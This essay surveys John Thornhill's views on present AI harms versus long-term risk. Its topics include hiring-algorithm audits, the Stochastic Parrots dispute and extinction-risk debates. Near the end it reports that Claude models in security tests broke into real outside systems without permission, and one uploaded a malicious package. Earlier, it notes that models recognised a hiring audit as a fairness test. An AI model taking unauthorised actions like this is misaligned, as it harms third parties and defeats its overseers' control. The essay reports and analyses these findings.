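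Algorithms are easier to test than people. Gao and colleagues gave their models more than 670,000 applications in the race test alone, holding every other detail constant, which would be impossible with human recruiters. But the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found the evidence "far less clear" on whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than people do. A biased algorithm can also affect many more applicants than a prejudiced manager at one firm, since almost all of America's 500 largest companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

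Being able to audit an algorithm is also less useful if the audit tests too little. Hiring software vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) knew of none that had let independent researchers check whether the products could identify good workers. A lottery would pass a bias audit even though it can't identify good workers. One video interview tool, Retorio, gave the same recording a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

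The format of an audit can also affect its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models had to score applicants, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four. No racial difference remained significant after statistical correction, and the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. When the four applications were identical except for names signalling race, the models ranked them all equal and usually identified the exercise as a test of fairness. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an employer who tested the models only with near-identical applications would learn almost nothing about how they rank applicants of varying quality.

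Sometimes the organisation that runs an algorithm also controls what the public learns about it. In summer 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said its system for detecting benefit fraud raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. That December, documents released under freedom of information law revealed an internal assessment which found that the system wrongly picked out some groups for investigation more than others, based on age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to a Guardian report quoted in Boing Boing's *Britain's AI-based benefit fraud detector unfairly targets minorities* (2024).

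Part of the department's defence, reported in The Guardian's *Revealed bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud*, was that a person still makes the final decision on each payment. That may protect an innocent claimant's money, but the claimant will already have been investigated. The person deciding must also be willing to doubt the computer. Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal?* describes a Post Office investigator who said he was not "technically minded" enough to question Horizon.

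Narayanan therefore puts more weight on explanations and appeals for the people an algorithm affects, which many of those accused of welfare fraud did not have. Thornhill similarly advises listening to people on the front line. The sub-postmasters knew that their accounts were wrong, and a bias audit would not have caught Horizon's errors if those errors affected every group alike.

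## How does he weigh present harms against long-term risks?

Thornhill thinks governments should work on both present harms and long-term risks. By April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, some researchers were warning that AI might kill everyone, while others replied that such talk hid the damage AI was already doing. He wrote that one could "only pity the policymaker" trying to respond. In *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, reposted by Today in the Markets, he advised policymakers to "take both sets of concerns seriously" and to distinguish the immediate risks from the longer-term ones. Few people would object to that advice, but it does not settle how much money, legislation and official time each should get.

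### The AI-ethics critique

The case for focusing on present harms, and on the power of the companies behind them, owes much to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, published it in March 2021 with Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*. They asked whether language models could be too big.

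They were partly worried about carbon emissions. They cited an estimate that developing one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about five tonnes a year. Google researchers later argued that the estimate was far too high. That weakens the complaint, which was mainly about who suffers the effects of the emissions. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, yet nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi.

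The paper's argument about data has held up better. Internet text overrepresents people who post often, so even a huge collection is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered training text for an earlier model by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. Developers then filtered such collections with lists of banned words, which also removed some of what gay and transgender people wrote about themselves. Bender and her co-authors expected models to absorb the dominant views in what remained. Later training can apparently reverse such a bias, as in the hiring experiments by Gao and colleagues.

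"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning. Its example of the danger is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The parrot comparison has dated for much the same reasons as Thornhill's comparison with auto-complete. But the paper's claims about data and corporate power do not depend on it, since a model that understood language could still belong to a company that nobody supervises.

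Gebru lost her job over the paper before it appeared. She and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In November 2020, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked who had objected and set conditions for staying, saying she would work out a leaving date if Google refused them. Google ended her employment with immediate effect on 2 December.

Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned and that the company had accepted her decision. "Fired" seems more accurate, because she had offered to discuss a departure date and Google chose one without her. Dean also said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing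 her of moving confidential files out of the company.

Gebru's later criticism targets the goal of the big AI companies as well as their conduct. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in April 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, to a family of futurist movements. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven of them, including transhumanism, which hopes to improve on human biology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres linked these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse come from the same circles, and that both divert attention from people whom the industry already exploits or harms.

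The history may explain why some founders want AGI, but it cannot show whether AGI would be dangerous. People can fear losing control of a powerful machine without having heard of these movements. Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument, which is stronger. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, and nobody can do that properly for a system meant to do everything. Someone worried about loss of control could fully accept that argument.

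### Thornhill's answer in 2023

Thornhill published the column on 20 April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, had called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models, in an open letter signed by more than 27,000 people. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to go further by banning AGI research and, if necessary, enforcing the ban with air strikes on data centres. Thornhill called this kind of talk "hyperventilating". He then reported the reply of the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors, who wanted attention on "very real and very present exploitative practices" instead of an imagined utopia or apocalypse.

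Thornhill did not choose between present harms and long-term risks. He quoted John Tasioulas, director of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, who thought safety researchers and ethicists were mostly arguing about different things. Tasioulas thought the safety researchers blamed the technology and looked for a technical solution, while the ethicists looked at the society and economy around it.

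For present harms, Thornhill wanted every regulator to consider how AI affected its field, enforce existing law on matters such as privacy and human rights, and think about updating that law. For long-term risks, he wanted a debate about "more radical approaches". He liked the investor Ian Hogarth's plan for an international agency to research AGI, modelled on the Cern physics laboratory, but found it hard to imagine anyone setting one up quickly. He ended by calling keeping machines under human control the governance challenge of the age.

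He took both present harms and long-term risks seriously but put most of his ambition into one of them. Ten months earlier he had wanted stronger laws on facial recognition. The data regulator was late to discover bias in the police database, which suggests that existing regulators are a weak safeguard.

Thornhill shares the critics' distrust of the companies. He called it "madness" to expect profit-driven firms alone to protect society's interests in the pursuit of AGI, however remote the possibility of achieving it. But his remedy, Hogarth's agency, would not satisfy Gebru. It would continue the pursuit of AGI under public control, and she objects to that pursuit.

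He probably also wrote the Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted two weeks earlier as *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* (2023). The reprint credits the newspaper but names no author. The writer separated three strands of the argument about AI: the moral panic that greets most new technology, the commercial motives behind some moral stances, and the real alarm of serious experts. The experts' alarm mattered most to the writer, who thought it worse that big technology companies were shrinking their ethics teams. The writer described Gebru and Mitchell as early critics whom Google "later fired", which is Gebru's version of her departure. The writer wanted independent bodies with the power to audit companies' algorithms and restrict their use, a firmer proposal for present harms than anything in the column of 20 April.

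### The podcast series

Later that year, Thornhill and his FT colleague Madhumita Murgia presented a five-part Tech Tonic series on the same dispute. They opened it on 14 November with *Superintelligent AI* (Murgia and Thornhill, 2023), asking how close human-level AI was and whether a superintelligent successor might threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research led to today's AI, was worried, but Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, was not. They also interviewed Yudkowsky, who had been warning of this threat for more than two decades.

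In the second episode, Murgia and Thornhill asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, why companies were building machines that they said they feared. LeCun returned, and Bender also spoke.

The fourth episode dealt with the ideology that Gebru criticises. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described the Extropians, futurists who exchanged ideas on a mailing list in the early 1990s. Murgia and Thornhill also heard from Gebru and from Connor Leahy, whose company Conjecture works on AI safety. Leahy fears that people will lose control of AI, a fear Gebru regards as a distraction, but both explained why the Extropians' continuing influence troubled them. Their agreement fits Tasioulas's view that the two camps are not simply opposites.

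The public descriptions of the episodes do not record what the presenters concluded, and the guests' views cannot be taken as theirs. The choice of guests and questions shows some of the presenters' priorities. Two of the nine people named in these three episodes, Bender and Gebru, speak for the AI-ethics critique. Although a critic could say that a series about superintelligence diverts attention from present harms, Murgia and Thornhill let the two question its premise, and the reading list for the second episode included an article on whether algorithms allocate organ transplants fairly.

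### Has his view moved?

Thornhill was writing about the risk of losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, probably from 2019, he reported the views of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell thought a machine pursuing one fixed objective could cause human extinction. He wanted systems that would check with people as they went along.

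Russell compared such a machine to the fossil fuel industry, which maximises its profits at everyone else's expense and has "outwitted the rest of the human race". In this comparison, a present harm and a long-term risk both come from a badly chosen goal. Thornhill noted that Russell was still something of an outlier in his field, and concluded that AI is too important to leave to computer scientists.

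By April 2023 he thought the danger was closer. He wrote that the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, had seemed fantastical in 1964 but no longer seemed so fantastical. The founder of a leading AI company had told him it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to expect AGI by 2030. The clearest change in his published views is in how likely he considers the risk. Both before and after this change, he thought people outside the industry should have a say.

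His later work is harder to interpret. The broadcaster Keen interviewed him at the technology conference DLD, and according to the show notes he "distinguishes the truth from the fiction of today's AI hysteria". "Hysteria" is the show's word. Thornhill did use the word "hyperventilating", but to describe calls to shut down AGI research, not every warning about the future. In August 2023 he wrote *The sceptical case on generative AI*. According to Pathway (2023), a start-up mentioned in it, he described investors' bets on companies that could apply the technology to real problems.

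Thornhill continued to write about present harms. *AI is the frenemy of freedom*, probably from 2024, describes how the owner of Madison Square Garden had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it, even from ice hockey games. The lawyers sued over the ban as well.

In the most recent column found, *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) argued on 16 October that investors had probably created two bubbles at once, one building useful infrastructure and the other merely speculative. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt told him that AI was "underhyped" and would one day far exceed human abilities, while the scientist Stephen Wolfram dismissed AGI as "a meaningless thing". Thornhill did not take a side on AGI, although he saw "little doubt" that AI was opening up scientific and economic possibilities. In a discussion at London Business School, he and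 Professor Michael Jacobides similarly described AI as both a bubble of hype and a huge transformation.

A column about share prices is weak evidence that he changed his mind about extinction. In 2026 he appeared on Tech Tonic again, this time as a guest, to discuss whether Anthropic could sell ever more powerful models and still call itself the safety-conscious company. No 2026 column of his on AI safety has turned up, so his April 2023 advice is his latest known position on how to weigh the two kinds of risk.

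### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The accusation is partly about motive. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls that until a few years ago, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven ones. It cites American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 that never mentioned the collapse of society. It argues that once the EU's AI Act threatened their profits, companies could talk about future dangers to make current ones look smaller and portray themselves as the only people able to control their creations. Ball made a similar charge in 2026 in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

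AI companies can certainly gain from talk of extinction, but that does not explain everyone who talks this way. Yudkowsky wanted to close their laboratories, by force if necessary, which is hard to see as a sales pitch. The AI Act also fits poorly with the claim that such talk distracts from present harms. The EU adopted it in 2024, after a year of public warnings about extinction, and kept its rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. Legislators have since postponed those rules, but the delay does not show that anyone was distracted.

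The best direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), studied the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

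This is good evidence against the simplest form of the crowding-out claim, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. They also did not test the effect on parliamentary hearings, research grants or newspaper space, where crowding out is most likely because, unlike worry, these are limited. A committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes three to loss of control has seven left for everything else.

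One can argue for putting present harms first because resources are scarce, without claiming that long-term risks are a distraction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues for tackling more urgent harms first, especially as researchers have fewer resources. This argument is stronger than Ball's because it doesn't require anyone to be acting in bad faith. Its weakness is that some precautions take years to prepare. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects treating "speculative risk" as a separate, low-priority category, or putting off preparation for a risk because it is not immediate enough.

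Loss of control became a less speculative risk in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their targets were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Britain's AI Security Institute separately found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Schneier (2026) read the instructions for those tests and concluded in *Entries Tagged "AI"* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. A model that exploits a loophole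 can still do something nobody wanted, which is what Russell feared. These models acted against real systems without permission, so a limited loss of control is now a present harm as well as a long-term risk, though none of this shows that models would resist being switched off or that they could cause extinction.

The opposing case is that many of the same remedies would address both camps' concerns. The column in The Irish Times proposed an independent auditor with the power to restrict a model, and such an auditor could check it both for bias and for a tendency to break into computers. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors agreed with some of what the pause letter recommended, including ways to tell real media from synthetic, although they thought hype overshadowed these recommendations. They also wanted companies to document and disclose their training data, which would help an auditor looking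 for either kind of fault.

The two concerns overlap only in part. A pause in training the largest models would not have helped Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested after a facial recognition search, because the software was already years old. Stricter rules for police databases would not stop an experimental model from breaking into a stranger's computer. Where the remedies differ, a minister with room for only one bill still has to choose, and Thornhill's advice to take both concerns seriously does not settle that choice.
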